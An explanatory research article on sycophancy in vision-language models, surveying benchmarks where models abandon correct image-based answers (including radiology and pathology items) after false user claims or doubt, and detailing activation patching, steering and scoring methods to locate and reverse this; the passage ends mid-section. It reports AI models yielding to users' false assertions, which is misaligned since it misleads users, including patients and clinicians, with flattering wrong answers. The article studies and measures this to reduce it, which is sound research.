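# Activation patching and steering to restore image-consistent answers after false user claims

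## What happens when a user misdescribes an image to a model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images, which it converts into vectors and processes together with text. VLMs often answer a question about an image correctly, then get it wrong after the user makes a false claim about the image. Giving up a correct answer to agree with the user is called sycophancy, a term from research on text-only chatbots. Some researchers have tried to reverse the error by changing the model's internal activations while it runs and checking whether the first answer comes back.

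A user shows a model a photograph of a red car and asks "What colour is the car?", with the options red, blue, green and white. In the neutral run, the prompt contains only the picture and the question with its options, and the model answers "red". In the misled run, the prompt also contains a false claim, which is a user's statement about the image that the image contradicts. Here the user says that the car is blue, and the model answers "blue". The two runs differ only in the false claim, so the switch must come from how the network processes that sentence alongside the picture.

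### From pixels to an answer

A network called a vision encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in this research, uses a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which gives 576 vectors. A small connecting network then maps these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens occupy positions in the input sequence, just as the words of the question do.

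The language model itself is a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If h(t, l) is the vector at position t after layer l, then

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l),

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of a feed-forward block, which works on position t alone. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It scores the relevance of each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions contain. This is how the colour of the car can travel from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt, where the answer has to come out. After the final layer the model turns the vector at that last position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. For the car, what matters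 is the difference

Δ = logit(red) − logit(blue),

which is positive in the neutral run and negative in the misled run. The claim need not erase anything to change its sign. It only has to add more to "blue" than the picture adds to "red".

The LLaVA and Qwen-VL families place image tokens in the text sequence, so the same attention heads connect words to each other and to the image. Llama 3.2-Vision instead keeps the encoded image outside the sequence, and text positions attend to it through separate cross-attention layers. An experimenter can therefore overwrite the residual stream at the image tokens in LLaVA. Llama 3.2-Vision has no image tokens in its sequence, so the nearest equivalent is to overwrite the output of its cross-attention layers.

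The order of the image and the claim also matters. In most models that use image tokens, text after the image cannot affect the activations at those tokens. If the claim follows the image, these activations are therefore identical at every layer in the neutral and misled runs, and copying them from one run to the other would change nothing. The claim can only alter what information later positions take from the image tokens and how they use it. PaliGemma is an exception because its image tokens and prompt attend to each other.

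### Four conflicts that the literature often merges

False claims about an image can also come from the material itself, such as a caption printed across the picture or a retrieved radiology report that does not match the X-ray. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) studied the radiology case in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven video models on 5,063 cases, each with three versions of one clip: one without an on-screen claim, one with an accurate claim, and one with a claim that misstates a single visible fact. Mean accuracy was 90.1% without a claim and 51.9% with the misleading one. Of the answers that were right without a claim, 42.8% changed to the option that the false text supported and only 0.6% to any other wrong option, so general confusion cannot explain the loss. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the most resistant model, still lost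 23.4% of its correct answers this way. No user expressed a view in these tests, so an intervention that weakens agreement with users might not reduce such errors.

In other experiments, the model has to judge a false statement about an image. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested twelve open models of 256 million to 10 billion parameters. They paired each of 128 photographs with five types of false assertion at ten levels of persuasive force, making 6,400 prompts per model. The assertions gave the wrong object, attribute or count, denied that a visible object was there, or backed a falsehood with an appeal to authority. The model had to reply AGREE or DISAGREE, and if it disagreed, it received a second, more forceful message. Final agreement ranged from 3.7% for SmolVLM-500M to 99.5% for PaliGemma2-10B. On average, the second message changed 55.4% of the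 initial DISAGREE replies to AGREE.

These figures are hard to interpret as rates of sycophancy. Shah and colleagues did not first ask a neutral question about the same fact, so their data do not show which facts a model could report unprompted. Every assertion was also false, so a model that printed AGREE whatever the picture showed would score 100%. Some of the results look as if they came from models responding in roughly this way. The two LFM-2-VL models have identical rates at both turns (80.7% and then 96.5%), although one is about five times the size of the other, and BLIP-2, an unrelated model, also has a rate of 80.7% at the first turn. The study's main claim is that models agree less often when their vision encoders better predict activity in early human visual cortex. The evidence for this is at most suggestive, because the correlation is −0.44 over only twelve models, with a permutation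 p-value of 0.07.

A model can misdescribe an unusual image even when the user has said nothing false. If it is shown a photograph of a blue banana and says the banana is yellow, it is following what it learned about bananas in training, not a user's claim. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that come from internal priors, from conversational pressure and from text inside the visual input.

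These differences determine which comparisons an experimenter can make. With a false claim or a false caption, the experimenter can delete the words to get a neutral run in which everything else stays the same. Deleting a statement that the model has to judge also removes the question. For the blue banana, the experimenter has to compare against a different picture, such as one of a yellow banana, so the two runs differ in the banana's color, which is the fact at issue.

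### Naming a wrong answer and merely doubting the right one

A user can also challenge a model without saying anything false. If a model answers "red" and the user asks "Are you sure?", the question doesn't suggest another color, so the model may switch to blue, green or white, or withdraw its answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of suggesting a specific answer to text-only models. When they added one to an otherwise unchanged objection, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

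The best evidence for VLMs comes from *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026), which tested 42 compact models released between March 2024 and April 2026. After a correct answer, each model faced up to three turns of pressure: a mild request to reconsider, an expression of doubt, and a plausible but wrong hint. On average, models changed 20.0% of correct answers after the request to reconsider and 15.8% after the expression of doubt, although neither turn proposed a false answer. They changed another 17.7% after the hint, and 86% of those changes adopted the answer it suggested. The dialogue stopped at the first change, so later turns tested only the answers that had not yet changed, and the three percentages do not rank the kinds of pressure.

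These results show that a good part of what benchmarks count as sycophancy is instability. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 7.8% of its correct answers through all three turns, but had already lost 68.6% of them before the hint. GPT-4.1 mini lost 55.8% when the user only expressed doubt, then resisted the false hint on 83% of the remaining items. A method that blocks the influence of a falsely suggested word, such as "blue", would have little to act on when the model changes its answer before the user says that word.

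### How often current models give way

The cleanest test is to ask the question first, keep only the items the model gets right, and then add a claim that names a wrong answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) did this with five models current that year, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The 462 questions covered clock faces, pathology images, figures from mathematics competitions, and photographs that test for racial stereotypes. The user's claim took five forms: a flat statement, a stated belief, a confident conviction, a claim to authority, and an appeal to what others think. It came either with the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that changed to the user's wrong one.

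| Model | Flat statement, with the question | Mean of five forms, with the question | Flat statement, second turn | Mean of five forms, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9 | 43.4 | 68.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60.4 | 40.1 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30.8 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.5 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 52.7 | 36.9 | 31.3 | 10.8 |

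The flat statement is the closest match to the red-car item. It generally misled models the most, more than claims of authority or consensus, and still did when Islam and colleagues reworded the messages. Explicit reasoning before the answer does not prevent the problem. Earlier benchmarks, such as MM-SY for still images and VISE for video, had documented it in older models.

In *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,000 items from three sets of questions about medical images and applied seven kinds of pressure to answers that models first got right. On average across the seven, models gave up between 26.67% and 80.26% of those answers, depending on the model. Corrections from a supposed expert were among the most effective kinds of pressure, and Claude-3-Haiku abandoned 96.61% of its correct answers under them.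 A model's accuracy without pressure was a poor predictor of its resistance to pressure, and models gave up correct answers to yes/no questions more often than to questions about organ systems. The study also tested a prompting procedure, VIPER, which filters the social content out of the user's message and then requires an answer based on the visual evidence. The models tested, including GPT-4o and the Claude 3 family, are now old, but VIPER recovered 24.6% of the lost answers on average, which is a useful minimum for methods that intervene inside the network to exceed.

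*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) reports 19,200 conversations with four open models about 400 yes/no radiology questions. A scripted user contradicted each correct answer up to ten times, and in half of the conversations also attached a forged prescription that stated the wrong answer. When the system prompt did not disclose that the documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Adding the forgery raised the share of correct answers abandoned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6% with one script, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9% with another.

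These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B agreed with only 8.5% of the false statements in Shah and colleagues' test, but it changed more than half of its correct answers after pushback in Ahmed and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in subject matter, number of turns and reply format, any of which could explain the gap.

### What an intervention might repair

Researchers intervene on the misled run in three main ways. Activation patching replaces an activation in the misled run with the corresponding one from another run, such as the neutral run of the red car. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. Amplification strengthens the image's influence, either by increasing the attention that text positions give to the image tokens or by scaling up the visual features. Researchers usually measure success by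 the restoration rate, the share of misled answers that an intervention changes back to the image-consistent answer. All three methods need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can measure how often false claims change GPT-5.4-Mini's answers but can test these interventions only on open models.

Whether a repair is possible depends on what went wrong, and at least three failures could produce the answer "blue". The model may never have encoded the colour, in which case "red" was a lucky guess. A guess succeeds a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with yes/no questions, so keeping only the items a model first answered correctly still leaves some guesses in. On the 150 yes/no pathology questions used by Islam and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini got 83 right and Mistral-Small-4 got 79. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and tosses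 a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2A − 1, or about 11% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 5% for Mistral-Small-4. On that assumption, some 67 of GPT-5.4-Mini's 83 correct answers were luck. The assumption is crude, since a real model may lean towards "yes" when it guesses, but the pathology set is also the one on which the models' written reasoning gave way most often.

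A further experiment in the same study supports this. On three of the models, Islam and colleagues took items on which a model had yielded to all five forms of pressure and replaced its reasoning under pressure with its own correct reasoning from the unpressured run, leaving the user's claim in place. This restored 79.2% of the lost answers on the mathematics problems and 31.4% on the pathology images. They suggest that pathology answers depend less on step-by-step derivation, but weak perception of the pathology images would produce the same gap.

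Alternatively, the model may have encoded the colour but not retrieved it for the answer. In that case the image tokens still carry "red", but the attention heads that would bring it to the last position draw on the user's sentence instead. It is also possible that the colour reached the last position and raised the logit for "red", but the logit for "blue" rose more. Some replies collected by Ahmed and colleagues look like evidence for this last failure. When asked about a CT scan showing two kidneys, Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the user's "No" but added in the same reply that the scan clearly shows both kidneys. However, the model's earlier correct answer was still in the conversation, so the remark may have come from that text rather than the image.

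In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tried to sort such cases by replacing pictures with blank ones and testing nine open models on 9,000 model-question pairs. In 5.6% of the pairs, the model did not detect that the picture was missing. In 28.1%, the model detected the blank picture and this affected its output, but it still committed to an invented answer. Hong and Quan call this second failure visual sycophancy, although no user had made a claim. The two failures may also not be fully distinct. In the X-ray study, Eldagla and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between scan and report leaves the model's uncertainty unresolved, so there is no settled verdict for the text to outweigh.

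The three interventions should have different effects in each case. Amplifying the image cannot help if the colour was never encoded, and should help most if the answer position failed to retrieve it. If the claim outweighed colour information that had already reached the answer position, subtracting the claim's contribution should be enough to correct the answer. Patching is harder to interpret, because an activation taken late enough in the neutral run already contains the answer "red", whether the model got the colour from the image or guessed it.

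## How does patching from a neutral prompt work?

To bring back the answer "red" by activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from the neutral run (the donor) into the misled run (the recipient). This can show where in the network the false claim takes effect. It is less useful as a remedy, because anyone who can run the neutral prompt already has the neutral answer.

### The procedure

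The steps are the same for VLMs as for text-only models, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a practical guide:

1. Ask each question with and without the false claim. Keep the items that the model answers correctly in the neutral run and wrongly in the misled run.
2. Run the neutral prompt again and store its activations.
3. Choose what to copy: a layer, a component (the whole residual stream, one attention head or a feed-forward block) and a token position.
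4. Run the misled prompt and overwrite the activation at the chosen place with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers run normally.
6. Score how far the output has moved from the misled answer towards the neutral one, then repeat for other layers, components and positions.

The selection of questions in step 1 affects how to interpret all the later results. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, screened 2,476 four-option science questions for three text-only models. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still chose the correct answer after they swapped its letter with that of each wrong option, and after they swapped the texts but left the letters in place. A model that habitually answers "(D)" can pass the first test by luck, but it fails the swaps. At least one wrong option also had to beat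 the correct one when the user stated that wrong option as an opinion. If several did, they used the one with the strongest effect. Similar screens would remove many lucky guesses from a set of image questions. The resulting sample contains only answers that a claim can overturn, so a restoration rate measured on it does not describe ordinary conversations.

After the patch in step 4, the later layers process a mixture of activations from the two runs. If the experimenter overwrites the whole residual stream at the last position, all other positions keep their activations from the misled run. Later attention heads can then move information about the claim back into the last position, and a patch in an early layer may fail for that reason alone. In a sweep through the layers, the results at both ends are known in advance. Copying the last position's vector before the first layer changes nothing,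 because both prompts end with the same token. Copying it after the final layer must reproduce the neutral logits, because the model computes them from that vector alone. Every such sweep therefore goes from no restoration to full restoration, and the informative result is the layer at which restoration rises.

### Scoring a patch

The usual score, the normalized logit difference, compares Δ (the logit of "red" minus that of "blue") in the neutral, misled and patched runs:

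(Δpatched − Δmisled) / (Δneutral − Δmisled).

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin between the two answers, and 1 means it restored the full margin of the neutral run. Chen and colleagues use this formula, as do Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, which studies VLMs shown an object in an unusual colour.

If the neutral margin is 4 and the misled margin is −2, the gap between them is 6. A patch that raises the misled margin to 1 scores (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5 and returns the answer to "red". A patch that raises it only to −0.5 scores 1.5/6 = 0.25, and the answer remains "blue". The table adds two items on which the formula behaves differently.

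| Δneutral | Δmisled | Δpatched | Normalized logit difference | Higher logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 | red |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | blue |
| 1 | −5 | −2 | 0.50 | blue |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 3.00 | red |

"Red" overtakes "blue" when the patched margin passes zero, which happens at a score of −Δmisled/(Δneutral − Δmisled). That threshold is one third for the item with margins of 4 and −2, and five sixths for the item with margins of 1 and −5. We therefore can't tell from an average score of 0.5 how many answers patching restored. When the two unpatched runs barely differ, as in the last row, the denominator is small and the score becomes very large, so a few such items can dominate a mean.

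A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that support for "red" has recovered. Suppose the misled run gives "red" a logit of 10 and "blue" a logit of 12, and a patch damages the model so that both fall to 6. The margin rises from −2 to 0 and the score is 0.33, even though the patch restored no information about the car. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive, since a misled model starts with a high logit for the wrong answer and almost any damage will lower it. They recommend looking at the individual logits as well.

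Counting changed answers avoids some of these problems but hides partial effects, because several components may contribute to an answer even if none can reverse it alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) favors the fractional change in logit difference over the share of changed predictions for judging a patch. But a repair has to correct the answer, so it makes sense to report both measures. The result also depends on which changes are counted. The flip rate that Lietzow and colleagues report includes any change in the model's top answer, so a switch from "blue" to "green" would count, whereas the restoration rate counts only a return to "red". On one task in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), patching gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score near zero. The accuracy figure took the best of a short list of candidate answers, while the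 restoration score used probabilities over everything the model could have written next.

### The opposite direction, and ablation

An experimenter can also copy activations from the misled run into the neutral run and check whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying in the other direction denoising. Denoising tests whether the neutral activation is sufficient to restore the correct answer, while noising tests whether the model needed that activation to keep it.

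The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads carry the claim to the last position, and either one alone is enough to make "blue" win. Replacing one head's output with its neutral output does not restore "red", because the other head still carries the claim. Copying either head's misled output into the neutral run does produce "blue". An experimenter who patched single heads only from neutral into misled would therefore conclude that neither head mattered. If "blue" wins only when both heads contribute, patching the neutral output of either head into the misled run restores "red", but patching the misled output of one head into the neutral run does not change the neutral run's answer.

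Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed, changed the prompt, and patched activations in both directions between the two runs. For example, they showed a model a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it is here or what colour a strawberry usually is. No user made a false claim, but the design is close to the one needed to study false claims, since only the words differ. Copying activations from the "here" run into the "usually" run began to change at least half of the answers 3 layers earlier than copying the other way in Qwen-VL 7B, and 19 layers earlier in LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

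Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero, instead of replacing it with the output from another run. If removing a head makes the false answer disappear, that head was necessary to produce it. In the strawberry experiments, Lietzow and colleagues removed 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads. This changed 68–96% of the answers that relied on stored knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of those that relied on the picture.

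Ablating a head is also less precise than patching it. Chen and colleagues point out that a head does mostly the same thing in the neutral and misled runs, so a patch replaces only the part that varies with the user's opinion. Setting the head to zero removes its other functions too, which can reduce accuracy on unrelated questions. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

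### Which positions can matter

Under causal attention, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Let c be the first position at which the neutral and misled prompts differ. Every position t before c then has the same activations in both runs at every layer, which follows by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, these positions hold the same words and image patches, so their vectors are equal in both runs. Now suppose the vectors are equal after layer l−1. The attention contribution a(t, l) depends only on the vectors at positions up to t, so it is the same in both runs. The feed-forward contribution m(t, l) depends only on the vector at position t after a(t, l) is added, so it is the same too. Layer l only adds these two contributions to the residual stream, so the vectors are still equal after layer l.

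Only the claim and the tokens after it can differ between the two runs. When the photograph comes before the claim, copying the image tokens therefore gives a score of zero, apart from rounding error, and this score doesn't measure how well the model saw the car. Copying the question also gives zero if it comes before the claim, as does copying the model's first answer when the user objects in a second turn. The claim's own tokens have no counterpart in the neutral run, so the positions left to patch are the words after the claim, the markers that open the model's reply, and the last position. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact in experiments with degraded pictures, where everything before the image is identical in the two runs.

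The result also helps interpret published null results. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) copied activations between items with different correct answers at three positions: the marker that opens the sequence, the last image token and the last text token. Nothing precedes the opening marker, so under causal attention its activations are the same for every prompt and a patch there cannot change an answer, but patches at the other two positions could have. In LLaVA, patching any single layer and position changed the answer in none of the 50 pairs, though the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of changed answers extends to 7.1%.

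If the user writes "The car is blue" before the photograph, the image tokens can attend to that claim, so their activations differ between the neutral and false-claim runs. Copying the image-token activations from the neutral run into the false-claim run then tests whether the claim altered the language model's representation of the picture. Because the claim shifts the image to later positions in the sequence, the experimenter must match image tokens by their order within the image. The result does not carry over to prompts in which the image comes first, because the image tokens there cannot attend to the claim.

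In models with bidirectional attention between image and prompt, such as PaliGemma, the claim can affect image and question tokens whether they come before or after it. Patching at any of these tokens can therefore replace activations that the claim altered.

In a cross-attention model such as Llama 3.2-Vision, the encoded image is the same in both runs, wherever the claim appears. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of this model's forty layers bring in visual information. An experimenter could copy the outputs of those layers at the last position from the neutral run into the run with the false claim. This would test whether restoring what the model retrieves from the image without the claim is enough to restore "red".

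### Unequal prompts, and how much to copy

The false claim makes the misled prompt longer than the neutral one, so the same position number can hold "colour" in one run and "blue" in the other. Patching only the last position avoids this problem, since both prompts have a last position. Chen and colleagues patched only there, even when the second prompt contained an extra exchange between user and model. To patch more positions, the experimenter can count backwards from the end and match the words that both prompts share.

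Matching positions by counting from the start of each prompt does not work when only one prompt contains the false claim. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, matches positions this way, cutting a longer donor to the recipient's length and copying activations at the positions they share. Before the inserted claim, the two prompts have identical activations, so copying them changes nothing. After that point, the same positions hold different words. Adding a filler sentence with as many tokens as the claim to the neutral prompt would align the two prompts exactly. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) similarly keeps prompts aligned when it corrupts text, by replacing the answer options with others that have the same number of tokens.

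The number of patched positions also matters. Patching only the last position tests only the information that has already reached it. Copying the residual stream at every position makes all later layers compute from donor activations, so the next token must be the donor's. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses full-sequence patching between recoloured pictures and their normal counterparts, and shows the answers changing accordingly. If the patch really covers the whole residual stream, this change confirms that the copying worked but does not locate the colour information. The same is true of copying every text position after the image, if the image is identical in both runs and the prompts have equal length.

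Longer replies cause a further difficulty. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) patched activations from a clean prompt into the same prompt with a sycophantic cue added, but did not patch the reply tokens. With this patch, Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model, avoided sycophancy 86% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model rereading the cue as it wrote. A VLM that reasons for several hundred words before answering would have many more chances to reread the cue.

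Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream first, then smaller components. A residual vector contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so patching it can restore an answer without showing which component was responsible. Patching one attention head replaces only that head's contribution. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one at a single position takes 1,024 extra runs per question, and most heads will have little effect alone. Path patching, the most fine-grained version, lets the replaced activation reach only one later component. It can show whether a head changes the answer directly or through another head.

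### What the donor brings with it

A successful patch finds activations that depend on the difference between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this difference is often broader than the experimenter intended. A donor prompt that leaves out "I think the car is blue" removes an opinion, the word "blue" and a sentence between the image and the answer. A donor that says "I think the car is nice" instead keeps the opinion and removes only the colour. A donor that says "The van behind it is blue" keeps the word but makes no claim about the car. If patching in a head's output from any of the three donors restores "red", that head is more likely to carry the false claim itself than a head that restores "red" only when the whole sentence is missing.

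"I think the car is red" should not be used as a donor to show that visual information has returned, because it supplies the answer in words, even though it differs from the misled prompt by only one word. A head that copies colours from the user's sentence would carry "red" in this donor and "blue" in the recipient, so patching it could restore the correct answer even if the photograph were blank. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses this type of contrast for text-only models, copying each head's activation from a correct-answer condition into a wrong-answer condition. Chen and colleagues object that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness instead of the opinion.

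In a two-turn conversation, the model's own first answer can also leak, as with the CT scan of two kidneys. Chen and colleagues use a two-turn design in which the donor prompt stops just before that answer, but the recipient prompt contains it. If an experiment on images used the same design, the model might recover "red" from the transcript rather than from the image.

### Controls

The simplest control is a self-patch, in which the experimenter copies the misled run's activation back into the misled run. If the output changes, the code has altered the activation or put it in the wrong place. However, a self-patch also passes when the patching code never runs, so it needs to be paired with a test that must change the output. Bhutani and colleagues require the donor and recipient activations to have the same shape and confirm that the patching code runs. They also check that zeroing each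 site changes at least one answer and that restoring the complete clean activation at the first site brings back the clean answer. Without such checks, a software fault can be mistaken for evidence that a layer does not matter.

When a patch restores the answer "red", it may have carried that answer from the donor, or it may only have displaced the false claim, so that the colour came from the recipient's own picture. A donor from a different item can distinguish these cases. Suppose the donor is a neutral run on a green car, with the same question and options. If the patched model answers "green", the patch carried the donor's answer. If it answers "red", the patch weakened the claim and the colour came from elsewhere in the recipient. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies this idea throughout its experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B. The donor and recipient differ in both image and question,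 and each kind of information that a patch might carry leads to a different answer.

Purely random donors are less informative when the answers are letters because, with four equally common options, about one donor in four has the same correct letter as the recipient and can restore it by coincidence. Chen and colleagues avoided letters by pairing unrelated trivia questions at random and measuring whether a patch raised the probability of the donor's stated wrong answer. Patching the heads that carry the user's opinion had about one fifth of the effect of patching those that retrieve the final answer, which suggests that most of the information in the opinion heads is meaningful only within its own prompt.

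The label-swapped prompt helps distinguish heads that carry the user's claim from heads that help select any answer. Suppose that "red" is option (A) and "blue" is option (B). The neutral answer is (A), but a user who insists on (B) may lead the model to answer (B). The label-swapped prompt removes the user's opinion and exchanges the letters, so the model correctly answers (B) for "red". Patching from the original neutral run pushes the answer towards (A) in both the misled and label-swapped runs, but only the misled run contains an opinion. A head that matters in both runs probably helps to select any answer, while one that matters only in the misled run is a candidate for carrying the claim. Chen and colleagues used this comparison to separate heads that register an opinion from later heads that retrieve an answer. Their models read only text, but the design could also work with a picture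 because the swap changes only the option letters.

### Corrupting the image instead

Many patching studies of VLMs corrupt the image and keep the text the same. The image tokens then differ between the runs even when the image comes before the text, so patching them can have an effect. These experiments show how visual information reaches an answer, but not how a claim overrides that information.

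Liu and colleagues corrupt the picture by adding Gaussian noise to all image representations before the first layer, at three times the standard deviation of the clean ones, which reduces accuracy on yes/no questions to about chance. They then restore one attention or feed-forward block at a time from the clean run and record Δpatched − Δcorrupt. Dividing this by Δclean − Δcorrupt gives the same type of ratio as the normalized logit difference. However, the clean run is not always right. Among the components they link to visual grounding, restoration on average favoured the correct answer when the model had answered correctly (+0.13 to +1.59 across five models) and the wrong answer when it had reported an absent object (−1.08 to −0.07). Liu and colleagues infer that the model's language habits have redirected what these components encode. A simpler explanation would account for much of the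 pattern, since any component that carries the clean run's decision will push towards that decision, even when it is wrong.

Noise also has technical problems. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in text models a slightly lower noise level can let the model recover the correct answer, so the corruption fails. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that noisy images are unlike the images the model normally processes. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of real pictures meant to differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, though the backgrounds can also differ. Patching between such pairs pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers of BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, whereas noise pointed only to the last layer. They find the middle-layer result more credible partly because it agrees with earlier research, which is a reasonable argument but not independent proof.

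*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) reduces such differences by editing a single region of the image. One program outlines the relevant object, another repaints it, and the researchers discard the roughly 10% of edits that failed or spilled into the rest of the picture. They keep items that the model gets right on the original and "wrong" on the edited version, and patch only the tokens affected by the edit. To test individual heads, they replace each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero would. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Strengthening helpful heads and weakening harmful ones raised accuracy to 89.5%, but the researchers had used the same questions to choose the heads. On POPE, a separate test of whether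 models report absent objects, the gain was at most 1.8 percentage points.

In these designs, an answer treated as "wrong" can correctly describe the edited image. For example, if V-SEAM turns a red car green, the model is correct to say that the car is not red, and a patch that restores the original answer makes it misdescribe the edited image. When the prompt instead contains a false user claim, the image is the same in both runs, so "red" is correct in both.

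The experiments of Bhutani and colleagues are a closer parallel because blurring or darkening a picture doesn't change the correct answer. They restored clean image tokens in runs on degraded pictures, layer by layer, and defined the repair limit as the first layer where this recovers less than half of what it recovers at the language model's input. Past that layer, restoring the image tokens comes too late for most answers because the information they depend on has already reached later positions. Bhutani and colleagues also show that copying degraded image tokens into the clean run produces the same mixture of activations as copying clean text tokens into the degraded run, so agreement between the two patches adds no evidence.

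The effect of a patch can also depend on the recipient's image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow*, text-token activations from a run on the original image were enough to recover the correct answer when the recipient's image was random noise, but they did not override another meaningful image. A misled run has an intact image of the red car, so results from noise images may not predict the effect of patching its text tokens.

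## Where does patching show a false claim taking hold?

The most detailed patching evidence comes from text-only language models, which have to get the correct answer from their training or from the wording of the options. Experiments on these models can show how a user's false claim changes an answer, but not how this happens when an image contradicts the claim. Fewer experiments have patched VLMs, and their results are harder to interpret.

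### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their misled prompt adds an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)" to a four-option science question. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the neutral run into the misled run, one layer at a time. In Llama, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the normalized logit difference began to rise around layer 12. They then copied the same activations into the label-swapped run, where the user states no opinion but the correct answer has a different letter. In that run, the normalized logit difference stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17.

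From layer 17 on, the last position holds an answer, so overwriting it changes the output of either recipient. Between layers 12 and 16, it does not yet hold an answer, but in the misled run it already contains something that later leads the model to choose the wrong option. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to read out an answer early, supports this reading. Up to layer 16, the correct option and the user's option both stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last position before the model retrieves an answer, and biases that retrieval.

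Chen and colleagues next patched the output of each attention head at the last position. After layer 16, a head's effects in the misled and label-swapped runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), as expected of heads that retrieve any answer. In the earlier layers the correlation was weak (r = 0.26), and a small group of heads, called "opinion heads", had an effect only in the misled run. Patching four of these heads in Llama cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

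| Model | Layers | Retrieval starts after layer | Sycophantic answers left after patching opinion heads | Most misled accuracy gained by ablating one head (points) | Most neutral accuracy lost by ablating one head (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 27 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

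The starting figure of 100% results from the screening. Of the questions Llama demonstrably could answer, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that could mislead it when the user endorsed it. The 13.5% is the share of answers that still matched the user's, so the remaining 86.5% may include other wrong answers. The ablation results are clearer on this point because they count correct answers. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion is spread over more heads, and removing any one of them helps much less.

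Mostly the same heads matter when the wording changes. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were also in the top ten for free-form trivia questions, for objections in a second turn, and for opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Given the result for descriptions, these heads probably don't just copy a word from the user's sentence.

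Most of this mechanism exists before a model learns to follow instructions. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base version of Llama, but instruction tuning more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's top ten, from 0.051 to 0.116. The average for the top ten retrieval heads barely changed (0.117 to 0.118). VLMs usually contain a language model of this kind, so they may well have the opinion heads too, though further training on images could change them.

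### What the patched heads contain

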